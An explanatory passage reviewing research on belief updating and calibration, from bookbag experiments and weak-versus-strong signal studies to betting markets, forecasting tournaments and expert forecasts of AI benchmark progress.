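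To catch a late reporter, a researcher has to check the rounds in which the second chip disagreed with the first. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, proved that a coherent forecaster (one whose probabilities obey the laws of probability) expects to pass any check of this kind if she updates on each day's events before forecasting the next. The researcher can choose which days to check using any information available when she made each forecast, but not the outcome, since he could then choose only the days when her forecasts did badly. Dawid suggests, for example, checking only the forecasts for days that follow a rainy day.

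Whether a forecaster appears calibrated can depend heavily on which days are checked. Foster and Vohra imagine weather that repeats a cycle of two dry days and two wet ones. A forecaster who always gives a 50% chance of rain is calibrated overall, and also on odd-numbered and even-numbered days taken separately. But it always rains after two dry days, so her forecasts for those days are miscalibrated.

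*On Individual Risk* (2014) extends this idea to forecasts that are calibrated on every group of cases that their background information can pick out. Any two sets of forecasts that meet this standard using the same information agree in the long run. Passing this stronger test does show that a forecaster has used the evidence.

That test is also much harder to run, because the tester needs to know what the evidence was. *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) uses the term "auto-calibrated" for forecasts that are right on average given only the forecast itself. An evaluator can check this without knowing what the forecaster knew. ECE tests only for this weaker property, so the late observer passes.

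### When only confirming news gets through

Delay does break calibration if it depends on what the news says. Suppose an observer takes in the second chip promptly when it matches the first but hasn't yet taken it in when it doesn't. She reports 94% in 680 of the 1,000 rounds and 80% in the other 320. Her average confidence is

0.68 × 94% + 0.32 × 80% ≈ 90%

The bag she favors is still the right one only 80% of the time, so she is overconfident by about ten points on average. Her 94% claims are well calibrated, and all of the error comes from her 80% claims, only half of which are true.

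Even so, her Brier score is 0.146, which is better than the 0.160 of the calibrated observer who updates late on everything. Using more of the evidence more than makes up for her miscalibration. A researcher who ranked the two by calibration alone would put them in the wrong order.

Delay in taking in confirming evidence instead produces underconfidence. An observer who updates only on contradicting chips says 50% when the chips differ, which is correct, and 80% when they match, when the correct figure is 94%. Her average confidence is about 70%, ten points below her accuracy.

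Besides updating too slowly, people may misread contrary evidence as support for what they already believe. *First Impressions Matter* (Rabin and Schrag, 1999) models people who sometimes do this, and shows that they become overconfident and can become nearly certain of something false. In the bag task, an observer who always read the second chip as matching the first would report 94% confidence in all 1,000 rounds and be right in 800. Someone who saw only the first chip and gave it double weight would give the same reports.

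### Starting out too sure

So far the observer has started from the correct prior. Suppose instead that a manager starts out 90% confident that each of her projects will finish on time, when only 60% do. She then receives progress reports, each with an 80% chance of correctly indicating whether the project will be late.

A manager who updates fully raises her confidence to 97% after one good report and lowers it to 69% after one bad report, but the correct figures are 86% and 27%. Averaged over all her projects, her confidence drops from 90% to 85%. A manager who gives evidence half its proper weight drops only to 89%. After five reports, the fully updating manager averages 68%, which is 8 points too high, and the half-weighting manager averages 79%, which is 19 points too high. Both started 30 points too high.

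Even full updating never entirely removes the initial error. The manager started with odds of 9 to 1 when they should have been 1.5 to 1, and her odds remain six times too high after any number of reports. This matters less as the evidence accumulates, because once the correct odds reach 1,000 to 1, being six times too high barely changes the probability. The manager who gives each report half its proper weight takes longer to reach that point, so her early optimism inflates her confidence for longer. Partial updating, which caused underconfidence in the bag task, therefore prolongs overconfidence here.

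The laws of probability allow a bad starting point. The statistician Joseph Kadane, commenting on Dawid's article, gave the example of a coherent person who is certain that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. Dawid's theorem says only that a coherent forecaster *expects* to be calibrated. This troubled Dawid because it means she must rule out long-run miscalibration however poor her record. He advised forecasters to treat their own probabilities as tentatively as the output of a statistical program and to revise them when the record is bad, even though the revision is incoherent. The manager would then start the next project with a probability nearer 60%.

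### Where the assumptions fail

These results depend on the observer knowing how reliable the evidence is. If she believes that chips are right 80% of the time when the true figure is 70%, full updating makes her overconfident by ten points. A half-weighting observer with the same mistaken belief would say 67%, which is only three points too low. Underweighting a source can therefore improve calibration when its reliability is overstated.

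The signals also have to be independent. If the second chip is only a repeat report of the first, an observer who counts both in full says 94% but is right 80% of the time. An observer who gives each report half weight says 80%, which matches their accuracy.

Finally, the result that delay leaves calibration intact holds only if the lag doesn't depend on the news, but in practice it often does. Suppose a company announces good results right away and delays bad ones. An investor who reads every announcement immediately will still be too optimistic unless she realizes that silence suggests bad results. In the bag task, if the experimenter announced the second chip only when it matched the first, an observer who heard nothing should drop from 80% to 50%.

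Stated confidence can also become unreliable when a forecaster ignores time passing without any news. Suppose an event has a 20% chance of happening in the first half of the year and, if it hasn't happened by then, a 20% chance of happening in the second half. In January, the correct probability that it will happen by December is 36%. Of 100 such events, about 20 will happen by July, and about 16 of the remaining 80 will happen by December. In July, the correct probability for those 80 is therefore 20%. A forecaster who still says 36% is far too high because she hasn't accounted for the six months in which nothing happened.

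## Do people change their beliefs by the right amount in experiments?

In the oldest experiments on this question, people changed their beliefs in the right direction but by too little. In the bag task, which the psychologists Phillips and Edwards reported in 1966 and Edwards described again in 1968, one bookbag held 700 red and 300 blue poker chips, and another held 300 red and 700 blue. Someone picked a bag at random and drew 12 chips from it, putting each one back before drawing the next. Suppose 8 were red and 4 were blue. The 4 blue chips cancel 4 of the red ones, leaving evidence worth 4 red chips. The odds that the bag is the mostly red one are then (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, so the observer should be 97% confident that it is, but most people said about 70%.

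An answer of 70% would have been right after a single red chip. People who say 70% after seeing the whole sample are giving it an evidence weight of 0.25. Edwards called this pattern conservatism. People changed their opinions roughly in proportion to what Bayes' rule required, but not by enough. However, 70% is also the share of red chips in the mostly red bag, and it is close to the share in the sample (67%). Some people may have been repeating one of those numbers instead of weighing the evidence.

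### Estimating the two weights

People could give too low an answer because they underweight the evidence or because they misuse the prior. In 1980 the economist David Grether published a regression that separates these errors by estimating the multipliers from the first section, *a* for the prior and *b* for the evidence.

The researcher knows the prior and the likelihood ratio for every question and finds the values of a and b that best fit the answers. Suppose a woman starts from an even prior, sees an 80% signal and says 70%. The log odds of her answer are 0.85 and the signal's log likelihood ratio is 1.39, so b is 0.61. She then gets the same signal about a claim with a 25% prior and says 50%, when the correct answer is 57%. With b known, her second answer implies that a is 0.77. The regression estimates a and b from thousands of answers and doesn't have to fit each one exactly. Answers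 of 0% or 100% have infinite log odds, so researchers have to drop or adjust them.

Benjamin's 2019 survey covers about 500 experimental treatments from 21 papers in which people judged between two possibilities. He concluded that "underinference is by far the dominant direction of bias", meaning that people usually gave evidence too little weight, and that the shortfall was larger for stronger signals. But when people in these experiments saw only one signal, its strength was always at least 60%, and nobody had tested how they responded to weaker ones.

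The other well-known error is neglecting the base rate, which corresponds to a value of *a* below 1. Suppose 15% of projects succeed, and a test that is right 80% of the time predicts that a particular project will succeed. The correct probability of success is 41%, but someone who ignores the 15% will say 80%. Higher stakes and plentiful feedback have done little to reduce this error.

Agranov and Reshidi (2024), in *Disentangling Suboptimal Updating*, gave some participants two signals at once instead of a prior and a signal. The two versions are equivalent because an 85% prior probability of failure carries the same information as a 50% prior plus a signal of failure that is 85% accurate. In a problem that used numbers from a classic paper by Kahneman and Tversky, the average answer from participants who saw both signals at once was statistically indistinguishable from the correct one.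 When the information came in two steps, people gave too much weight to whatever came last. It seems that people can use a base rate reasonably well if they get it alongside the other evidence, at least when the numbers aren't too difficult.

### Weak signals and strong signals

In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) tested the signals that earlier researchers had left out. They recruited 500 people online and described two decks of cards, one with more spades and the other with more diamonds. A computer chose a deck at random and showed one card from it, and participants gave the probability that it came from each deck. Each person completed 12 rounds, and the study used 16 signal strengths, from 50.5% to 95.3%. The decks had 337 or 1,665 cards, so participants had to interpret proportions such as 202 out of 337.

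Nearly everyone moved in the right direction. On average, though, people treated the weakest signals as more than twice as strong as they were, and the strongest as about two-thirds as strong. If L is the log likelihood ratio of the card, this curve fits the average response:

perceived L = 0.88 × L^0.76

For a 90% signal, L is the logarithm of 9, or 2.20. Raising that to the power 0.76 gives 1.82, and multiplying by 0.88 gives 1.60, which corresponds to a probability of 83%. For a 52% signal, L is 0.080, and the same steps give 0.129, which corresponds to about 53%. The table gives more values calculated from the curve.

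| Signal strength (correct answer) | Answer implied by the curve | Evidence weight |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 53.2% | 1.61 |
| 55% | 56.5% | 1.29 |
| 60% | 60.9% | 1.09 |
| 64% | 64.1% | 1.00 |
| 70% | 68.5% | 0.92 |
| 80% | 75.5% | 0.81 |
| 90% | 83.2% | 0.73 |
| 95% | 88.1% | 0.68 |

People over-update on signals with a strength below about 64% and under-update on stronger ones. This explains why earlier researchers, who mostly used stronger signals, kept finding conservatism.

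The over-updating is small in percentage points. A 52% signal moves people about one point too far, while a 90% signal moves them seven points too little. Over-updating matters more when weak signals accumulate. Ten independent 52% signals pointing the same way should raise a belief from 50% to 69%, but someone who overweighted each of them as in the table would reach 78%. In an earlier version of the paper with the same title (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2023), participants could also buy signals. They bought more weak signals and fewer strong ones than would have earned them the most money.

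When the two decks were identical, 96% of participants said exactly 50%, so the over-updating on weak signals didn't come from people changing their estimate whenever they saw a card. The payment rule doesn't explain it either. The researchers used a version of the binarized scoring rule, which Danz and his coauthors found can draw reports toward 50%. That may have exaggerated the under-updating on strong signals, but it would reduce over-updating on weak ones.

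In 2024 the researchers repeated the experiment with 500 more people and priors of one-half, one-third and one-quarter. They found the same pattern, with a switch at 68%. When they added a weight on the prior to the curve, they estimated it at 0.94, which means participants neglected the base rate only slightly. The design may have reduced this neglect because it showed the prior as a choice among two, three or four decks instead of a percentage.

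For a less artificial task, the researchers also asked 500 basketball fans to predict the winner of imaginary NBA games. They told each fan a team's current chance of winning, described a made or missed shot, and asked for a new probability. They then compared the answers with those of a calculator based on past games. Fans gave about 1.6 times the proper weight to shots in the first quarter, which are weak evidence of who will win, and less than two-thirds of the proper weight to shots late in the fourth quarter, which are much stronger evidence.

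However, the switch came at a much weaker signal. The curve for basketball has a multiplier of 0.40 and an exponent of 0.41, which puts the switch at the equivalent of a 55% signal, so 64% is not a fixed property of human judgment. The general pattern is more robust than that exact number, and the same researchers also found it in sports betting and stock options.

### Sample size, forecasts and retractions

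To judge a sample, unlike a single signal, people have to consider both the proportion of each color and the number of chips. Take two bags, one with 60% red chips and the other with 60% blue. Drawing three red chips out of three or 10 out of 17 implies the same 77% chance that the bag is the mostly red one, because red leads by three in both cases. The psychologists Griffin and Tversky found in 1992 that people pay attention mainly to the proportion and too little to sample size, so they find three out of three more convincing. Augenblick and colleagues confirmed that people react less to several signals than to one signal of the same total strength. This reduction was about the same for weak and strong signals, which suggests that neglect of sample size is a separate error from the one in their main experiment.

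It may still have a similar cause, since people who attend to only some of the features that determine the strength of evidence will miss part of what makes it strong or weak. In one of Augenblick and colleagues' models, the exponent in the curve equals the share of features a person attends to, so someone who noticed three of four equally important features would have an exponent of 0.75. The model predicts that people will be too insensitive to strength overall, but that they can err in either direction on a particular piece of evidence. For example, a person who looks only at an impressive proportion will over-update on a tiny sample.

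How much people change their beliefs also depends on the question they answer. In *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* (Fan, Liang and Peng, 2024), participants saw one month's growth in the stock price of a firm that was either good or bad. A good firm's stock price grew by 100 a month on average, and a bad firm's by 0. Participants gave the probability that the firm was good, and in another part of the experiment they forecast the next month's growth from the same information. The two answers should be the same number, since a firm with a 70% chance of being good has an expected growth of 70.

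| Type of answer | Judging the firm | Forecasting its growth |
|---|---|---|
| Under-updated | 61% | 40% |
| Over-updated | 24% | 54% |
| Didn't change from the prior | 30% | 22% |

Participants mostly under-updated about the firm and over-updated about its future growth. Answers that didn't change from the prior count as under-updating. The forecasts moved further largely because of two shortcuts. In 20% of forecasts, people answered 100 after good news or 0 after bad news, as though they were certain what kind of firm it was. In another 12%, they repeated the growth figure they had just seen. Leaving out these answers and the unchanged ones greatly reduced the gap. Reminding people of their probabilities while they made the forecast hardly affected it, so they don't seem to forecast by first judging the firm and then working out what to expect. People relied less on these shortcuts when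 the forecast was about a past month.

Ba, Bohren and Imas argue that people typically under-update in simple problems with two possibilities, like most bag tasks, but over-update when there are more.

Researchers have also studied how people respond when evidence is retracted. Suppose an observer has seen two red chips and is 84% confident, then learns that the second chip came from an unrelated bag. She should go back to 70%. Gonçalves, Libgober and Willis found, according to Augenblick and colleagues, that people under-update on strong signals and under-update even more when those signals are retracted. An observer who did this would stay above 70%. However, the earlier version of the paper by Augenblick and colleagues cites work by Bhuller and Sigstad in which people overreacted to the retraction of certain information that may count as weak.

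### Good and bad news about oneself

People might also update differently when they care about the answer. In 2011 Eil and Rao ranked participants by intelligence and attractiveness, then told them how they compared with other individuals in the group. Participants responded to good news roughly as Bayes' rule requires, but their response to bad news was more erratic and less sensitive to its strength. Möbius and colleagues gave people signals, each 75% reliable, about whether they had scored in the top half on an intelligence quiz. Participants updated too little on both good and bad news, especially bad news.

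Coutts (2019) compared questions about the self with questions about money and questions in which participants had no stake. Good and bad news had unequal effects on beliefs, but the same imbalance appeared when participants had no stake in the answer. An experiment with only personal questions can't distinguish vanity from a general difference in how people respond to confirming and disconfirming signals. The case for a special bias toward flattering news is therefore weaker than the first results suggested. Coutts also found that much of the conservatism came from people who didn't change their answers at all.

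### Answers that don't move

An average can hide this kind of behavior. If half the participants update fully and the other half ignore the evidence, the estimated evidence weight will be about one-half, even though no participant gives it that weight.

Research on how people learn about AI systems provides a good example. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people work with a simulated AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. In each of the three tasks, participants saw ten AI answers, learned after each one whether it was right, and then said how likely the AI was to be right in future. The benchmark was

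updated belief = (S × opening belief + successes) / (S + successes + failures)

where S is the number of past answers that the opening belief is worth. The researchers estimated S, where they could, by asking people in advance how one success or failure would change their minds. On average, people moved about half as far as the benchmark, which was partly based on their own predictions.

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) found in *The Belief Update Gate* that 67.3% of reports didn't change at all. Overall, reports moved 49% as far as the benchmark, but those that changed moved 95% as far.

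Rounding can make people who update correctly appear to ignore some evidence and overreact to the rest, so we shouldn't conclude that people either ignore evidence or update almost perfectly. Suppose a woman's belief correctly rises by two points after each of five successes, but she only reports multiples of ten. Her report stays the same four times and then jumps by ten. If we count only the jump, she appears to have updated five times too much, though her final report is correct. The correct changes in this experiment were often small enough for rounding to matter. With an S of 10, which the researchers used where they had no estimate, a success should raise an opening belief of 70% to only 73%, and a failure should lower it to 64%.

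Rounding is probably only part of the explanation. Some participants never changed their reports in 30 rounds, although the feedback differed from their beliefs as much as it did for everyone else. Their final estimates of the AI's accuracy were still off by an average of 29.5 percentage points. Participants who changed their reports at least once started slightly further off but reduced their error to 21.1 points.

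The larger the gap between the feedback and a person's belief, the more likely the person was to change their report. That would happen if people ignored changes below some threshold. In a comparison of 18 possible rules, a rule with such a threshold best fitted some people's answers, but "no change" fitted best most often, in 35.5% of the sequences. These classifications are uncertain, because when Biswas and colleagues simulated ten-round sequences from the threshold rule, their method identified it correctly only 48% of the time.

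Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, estimated another kind of threshold, based on how much a person already agrees with the advice. They showed 377 people photographs of faces and asked for the probability that each person was over 21. An AI system then announced "more likely over 21" or "more likely under 21", and participants could revise their answers. Across 60,252 pairs of answers, people who already put the chance above 62% didn't move on average when the AI said "over", and neither did people below 31% when it said "under". Only 46.7% of participants passed the researchers' test for a threshold, so this pattern describes the average better than it describes individuals.

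Participants changed their beliefs most when they were nearly sure and the AI disagreed. Bayes' rule predicts the opposite when changes are measured in percentage points. A 70% signal should raise a belief of 50% by 20 points but a belief of 5% by only 6, to 11%. Grether's equation has the same form, and it predicted these answers less well than two rules that don't use likelihoods. In one of those rules, people treat the advice as a requirement their belief has to meet. Someone who already thinks there is a 70% chance that the person in the photograph is over 21 meets the requirement "more likely over 21", so she doesn't change her belief. A Bayesian would usually become more confident, because an independent second opinion is evidence even when it agrees. But the AI judged the same photograph, so its opinion may have added little to what she had already seen.

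### Distrust or imprecision?

Perhaps people in bag experiments are right to be cautious. They may suspect a trick or doubt that the bags contain what the experimenter claims. As the example of the unreliable assistant showed, people who doubt the evidence should change their beliefs less.

In Edwards's problem, a Bayesian who reached only 70% after seeing 8 red chips and 4 blue ones would have to believe that each reported color matches the bag's majority color about 55% of the time, not 70%. For that to be true, more than a third of the colors would have to be misreported.

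Distrust also fails to explain over-updating. A person who doubts all signals should give even weak ones too little weight, but Augenblick and colleagues' participants gave them too much. Distrust doesn't fit Agranov and Reshidi's results either. When their participants had an even prior and one signal, the vast majority gave exactly the correct answer, even when it was close to 0% or 100%, though they had as much reason to distrust the experimenters as anyone else. Their correct answers aren't strong evidence that they understood Bayes' rule, however, because repeating the signal's accuracy is enough to get the answer right.

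Kovach and colleagues came closest to testing trust directly. They told about half of their participants how often the AI was right and how often it gave each recommendation for people over and under 21. They told the rest nothing about its accuracy. Both groups showed the same patterns, so uncertainty about the AI's accuracy is unlikely to be the main cause of those patterns.

Augenblick and colleagues propose that people know which way a signal points but have only a rough sense of its strength. A participant who sees that 202 of 337 cards are spades may not work out the proportion. She estimates the signal's strength and, knowing that her estimate is rough, adjusts it toward the strength she considers typical. This makes weak signals seem stronger and strong signals seem weaker. In their model, the exponent is the share of the variation in people's estimates (on a logarithmic scale) that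 reflects real differences in strength. An exponent of 0.76 would mean that about a quarter of the variation is noise.

If this is right, the pattern should be stronger when people's estimates are less precise. It was stronger in early rounds, among people whose answers were more erratic, and among people who did worse on a short test of resisting intuitive but wrong answers. When the researchers made the decks harder to compare, the exponent fell to 0.56. The pattern also seemed stronger among people who said they were less certain of their answers, but that estimate was less than two standard errors from zero.

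Distrust could still reduce updating in some experiments, and imprecision doesn't explain every error. Agranov and Reshidi gave people two signals that disagreed. Suppose one is 85% accurate and predicts that a project will fail, while the other is 80% accurate and predicts success. The correct probability of success is 41%. If the accuracies are 97% and 92%, still five points apart, the correct probability is 26%, because the 97% signal has odds of about 32 to 1 and the 92% signal has odds of less than 12 to 1. People made larger errors with pairs like the second, and Agranov and Reshidi argue that imprecision about the strength of each signal can't account for them. They think people have trouble seeing how quickly the strength of evidence grows as accuracy approaches 100%.

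## Do human forecasters and markets take in news on time?

In a bag experiment, the researcher can calculate the correct answer because she chose what went into the bags. Nobody can do that for an election or a war, so if a poll moves a forecaster from 60% to 65%, there is no agreed likelihood ratio to check her against. Researchers can still look for patterns in changing forecasts that correct updating would rule out, though a forecaster who reacts to news late can pass some of these tests.

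### Movement should match what people learn

Augenblick and Rabin's test, introduced in the first section, compares movement with the fall in uncertainty. The proof takes one line of algebra. Let p be today's belief and q the next one. Movement is (q − p)², the fall in uncertainty is p(1 − p) − q(1 − q), and the difference between them is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

Today's belief, p, is known, so 2p − 1 is a fixed number. By the martingale property, the expected value of q is p, so p − q averages zero, and so does the right-hand side. Expected movement therefore equals the expected fall in uncertainty. This holds for every step, so it also holds for the total, whatever kind of news arrives.

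Augenblick and Rabin illustrate the result with an observer who gives the probability that two fair coins, tossed one after the other, will both land heads. The observer's prior is 25%.

| Coins | Observer's beliefs | Total movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25% → 50% → 100% | 0.3125 |
| Heads, tails | 25% → 50% → 0% | 0.3125 |
| Tails, heads | 25% → 0% → 0% | 0.0625 |
| Tails, tails | 25% → 0% → 0% | 0.0625 |

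The four results are equally likely, so movement averages 0.1875. That equals the initial uncertainty, 0.25 × 0.75, which falls to zero by the end. If she saw both coins at once, her belief would jump to 100% a quarter of the time and fall to 0% otherwise, and movement would still average 0.1875. The average is the same for any question that correctly starts at 25% and eventually gets a definite answer.

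Beliefs that move too much tend to drift back toward 50%. For example, when a person gives a claim a 75% probability, that probability later falls, on average. Beliefs that move too little tend to drift away from 50%. Beliefs tend to move too much when people overweight the evidence or neglect the base rate, and too little when they underweight the evidence or overweight the prior.

The size of the excess movement in beliefs does not reliably indicate its cause. In simulations with 20 signals of 75% strength, Augenblick and Rabin found that giving the evidence a weight of 1.25 produced 27% too much movement, while giving the prior a weight of 0.75 produced 144% too much. Random errors in reporting also add movement. So does a starting belief that is too extreme, because later news tends to pull it back toward the middle.

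A single series of forecasts can be suspicious if it moves a great deal. If someone correctly starts at 25% and updates fully, total movement exceeds 3.75 at most 5% of the time. Eleven swings between 20% and 80% would exceed that threshold. But a single series can't be suspicious for moving too little. Suppose a politician will win unless he makes a gaffe before election day, and an observer starts at 50%. If he makes none, her confidence should rise slightly every day for months. These steady increases don't show that she was updating too slowly, because each day there was a small chance of a gaffe that would have sent her to 0%.

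The test also misses a constant delay. If the observer of the coins is always one toss behind, her beliefs might go 25%, 25%, 50%, 0% instead of 25%, 50%, 0%. The movement and the fall in uncertainty are the same but happen later. To tell whether people are late, researchers need to know when the news arrived or compare the forecasts with what happened afterward.

### Betting odds and option prices

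Markets produce long records of changing probabilities. If a bettor stands to win $3 or lose $1 on a team, the odds imply that the team has a 25% chance of winning. Augenblick and Rabin found that odds during sports matches on the betting exchange Betfair moved 4.6% more than they should have. Without very small trades, which seemed to add noise, the excess was 1.2%.

That near-equality hid two opposite errors. Augenblick and colleagues studied over 5 million Betfair transactions from about 260,000 sporting events and grouped them by the time left to play. The odds moved too much early in a game, when the score is weak evidence of who will win, and too little toward the end, when it is stronger. The basketball fans in their experiment made the same two errors.

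Augenblick and colleagues found a similar pattern in options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. An option's payoff depends on the level of the index on a fixed date, so researchers can use the prices of different options to calculate the market's implied probability for each range of values. The study used over 4 million daily option prices from about 5,500 trading days. Months before the options expired, the implied probabilities moved back and forth while uncertainty hardly fell. In the last two weeks, movement was equal to or less than the fall in uncertainty.

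To test this, they regressed average movement on the average fall in uncertainty at different distances from the end. Correct updating would give a line through zero with a slope of 1. The fitted line started above zero and had a slope below 1, so there was too much movement when little information was arriving and too little when a lot was.

However, prices reflect attitudes to risk as well as beliefs. Investors might pay 15 cents for a contract that pays $1 in a crash they consider only 10% likely, because that is when they would most need the money. A researcher who treated the price as a probability would think the investors were too pessimistic. This matters less for sports bets, since few people need money more when one team wins than when the other does. Augenblick and colleagues argue that it also matters less when they compare early and late trading in the same market. Attitudes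 to risk could still explain the switch if their effect on prices changed as the market neared its end.

These tests concern how far prices move, but there is also evidence about how quickly they move. After a company announces its earnings, its share price tends to keep drifting in the direction of its first reaction, as if investors had underreacted at first. But the stock market as a whole seems too volatile. Augenblick and colleagues suggest that signal strength may help reconcile these findings, because an earnings announcement contains a lot of information about a company, while most news behind daily market movements contains little.

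### When revisions predict errors

Economists often want to know how quickly forecasters take in news about a number, such as next year's inflation rate. In 2015, Coibion and Gorodnichenko proposed a regression that compares each error in the average forecast with the latest revision to it:

outcome − average forecast = k × (average forecast now − average forecast before) + noise

If forecasters have already taken full account of the news, a revision shouldn't predict the error that remains, and k should be zero. Suppose instead that news should raise everyone's inflation forecast by two points, but half of the forecasters haven't updated this quarter. The average rises by one point and is still one point too low, so k is 1. More generally, if a share λ of forecasters fail to update each quarter, then

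k = λ/(1 − λ)

If a forecaster has the same chance of updating every quarter, a k of 1 means that λ is one-half and the forecaster updates every two quarters on average. A k of 0.5 means that λ is one-third and the average wait is one and a half quarters. A negative k means that forecasts tend to overshoot and then reverse.

The conversion from k to a delay assumes that forecasters are inattentive, but k can also be positive when everyone updates immediately. Suppose that inflation will be two points higher than anyone expected, and each forecaster sees a different, imperfect indicator. The indicators average two points, but each is as much noise as information, so each forecaster should move only halfway toward hers. The average forecast rises by one point and k is again 1, even though each forecaster was right to discount her own indicator. The noise cancels out across the indicators, so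 the average forecast should have risen by the full two points.

For the same reason, the average can under-react while every individual over-reacts. If all the forecasters in this example move 80% of the way toward their indicators instead of 50%, the average rises by 1.6 points and is still 0.4 points too low, so k is 0.25. But if indicators like these are typical, the regression on individual forecasts gives a coefficient of about −0.38, because forecasters with high readings treat noise as information and overshoot.

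In 2020, Bordalo and coauthors reported that the average professional forecast of economic and financial variables generally moved too little in response to news, while individual forecasters mostly moved too much. A slow-moving consensus is therefore weak evidence that its members are slow. Regressions on individual forecasts can't show whether forecasters are late either, because a forecaster who correctly weighs what she has read will have a coefficient of zero even if she reads everything a month late.

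### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasting tournaments record each person's forecasts and the dates of any changes. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) studied a tournament about world politics that ran from 2011 to 2015. Their main sample was 515 people who had each changed their forecasts on at least ten questions. The median question was open for 81 days, and participants could update whenever they liked, but they made an average of only two forecasts per question, including the first.

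The researchers measured how often people changed their forecasts, how large the changes were, and how often people re-entered the same number. They measured these habits on half of each person's questions and accuracy on the other half, so that luck on a particular question couldn't affect both. The tournament's version of the Brier score runs from 0 to 2, where lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.5. An untrained forecaster with average habits had a predicted score of 0.36. With the other habits held constant, the predicted score was 0.33 for someone who made 2.8 forecasts per question and 0.39 for someone who made 1.1. It was also 0.33 for someone whose changes averaged 10 points and 0.39 for someone whose changes averaged 31. People who often re-entered the same forecast did slightly worse.

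The researchers also divided forecasters into four groups, with the dividing lines at 1.6 forecasts per question and an average change of 19 points.

| Usual changes | Brier score | Resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Large and infrequent | 0.432 | 0.174 |
| Small and infrequent | 0.394 | 0.200 |
| Large and frequent | 0.374 | 0.224 |
| Small and frequent | 0.292 | 0.293 |

Resolution accounts for about 85% of the gap between the best and worst groups, and calibration for the rest. We would expect something like this if the worst group used less of the available evidence, since missing evidence can reduce resolution without affecting calibration.

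Forecasters who update often and those who update in small steps both tend to be more accurate, but seemingly for different reasons. People who updated often were no more accurate than others on their first forecasts but much more accurate on their last. People who made small changes were already more accurate at the start, so they had less to correct. They also scored higher on tests of abstract reasoning, while frequent updaters knew more about politics and scored higher on open-mindedness.

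To test whether the forecasters reacted too much or too little, Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's last forecasts as if all their changes had been larger or smaller. Making the changes 20% to 30% larger improved the average Brier score by only 0.3%, and making them smaller worsened it by up to 4%. About 65% of forecasters would have done better with larger changes and 25% with smaller ones. These results suggest that the forecasters under-reacted slightly.

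The movement test suggests instead that forecasters change their forecasts too much. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to 3,408 forecasters from the same research program and found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. People who moved too much in the first half of a year tended to do so again in the second. Reporting errors could explain the excess only if they were very large, with a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points for beliefs near 50%. Atanasov and colleagues also found too much movement on average, although forecasters who made small changes came close to passing the test.

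Both results could be correct if many forecasters started out too sure. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 5% chance when 30% would be right. News will tend to pull her toward 30%, so her forecasts will move more than expected from a 5% start. The movement test would therefore show an excess even if she weighed the news correctly. Her forecasts would still end up too low, so larger changes would improve them. Neither study tested this explanation.

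### Would updating more often make people more accurate?

The tournament doesn't show that updating more often causes accuracy, because people chose how often to update. Frequent updaters logged in more often and clicked on more news links. Someone who follows the news closely will find more reasons to change her forecast and will also know more. Telling a less interested person to update twice as often wouldn't give her that knowledge.

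The scoring rules may also help explain why frequent updaters were more accurate. The tournament scored forecasts every day and carried each one forward until the forecaster changed it, so an old forecast could keep losing points. Timing mattered on about 92% of the questions, such as whether a leader would lose power by a certain date, and usually nothing changed. As in the earlier July example, a forecaster on such a question should usually lower her probability as the deadline approaches and the event still hasn't happened. Frequent updaters may have benefited from doing this even if they learned nothing else. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because the link between update frequency and accuracy was only slightly weaker on the remaining questions.

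The best causal evidence comes from an experiment in which the organizers randomly assigned about half of the participants to an hour of training on base rates, combining sources and responding to new information. The training improved accuracy by roughly 8% to 10%. Trained forecasters made 12% smaller changes to their forecasts and updated 15% more often, though the difference in frequency could have been due to chance.

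Atanasov and colleagues estimated that smaller changes accounted for 29% of the training's effect on accuracy and more frequent ones for 17%, but the second estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Because the organizers randomized only the training, both estimates also rest on the strong assumption that updating habits affected accuracy and not the reverse. If the training taught people to start from better base rates, their first forecasts would have improved and they would have needed smaller changes afterward. The researchers warn against just advising people to make smaller changes, because shrinking forecasters' actual changes made the forecasts worse.

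Extra updates may also matter less for people who already make many. Each season, the tournament named the top 2% of forecasters superforecasters and put them in teams. They averaged 5.1 forecasts per question and changed their forecasts by 11 points at a time. Superforecasters who updated more often were not clearly more accurate overall, though there were only 175 in the group.

### Expert forecasts of AI progress

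Expert forecasts of AI progress illustrate how hard it is to identify late updating. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 surveys, the median expert forecast for one coding benchmark, a standard set of test problems, was 14%. A model then scored 33%.

The experts may have been working from old results, or they may have known the latest results and expected slower progress. Suppose the best score on a test doubles every six months and has gone from 5% to 10% to 20%. One expert knows about the doubling but has missed the latest result, so she thinks the record is 10% and predicts 20% for the next round. Another knows the record is 20% but expects no further improvement, so he also predicts 20%. The next model scores 40%. Both forecasts were 20 points too low, but only the first expert was using an old result. Asking both for the current record when they made their forecasts would have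 revealed this difference.

Perhaps neither fault was involved. An expert whose best guess was 14% may have thought 33% quite possible, and one surprising result doesn't show that her range of possibilities was wrong. A panel's median can also respond too little to news even when the panelists respond correctly, as in the inflation example. That explanation is less convincing here because benchmark results are usually public, so experts don't have to rely on their own private indicators.

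Repeated surveys provide better evidence of whether experts update enough. If experts know the current record each time and keep predicting too little progress, the main problem is their view of how fast AI improves. But each miss is evidence about that speed. An expert who expected slow progress before the first survey may just have started with a poor model. If she expects the same slow progress after several misses in the same direction, she is also under-updating.

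## How well calibrated are people?

Someone who updates correctly on new evidence can still state the wrong confidence, for example because she started out too sure. To check people's confidence, psychologists give them quizzes, ask how sure they are of each answer, and compare that with how often they are right. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) reviewed the early studies and found overconfidence in most tasks, although weather forecasters were quite well calibrated.

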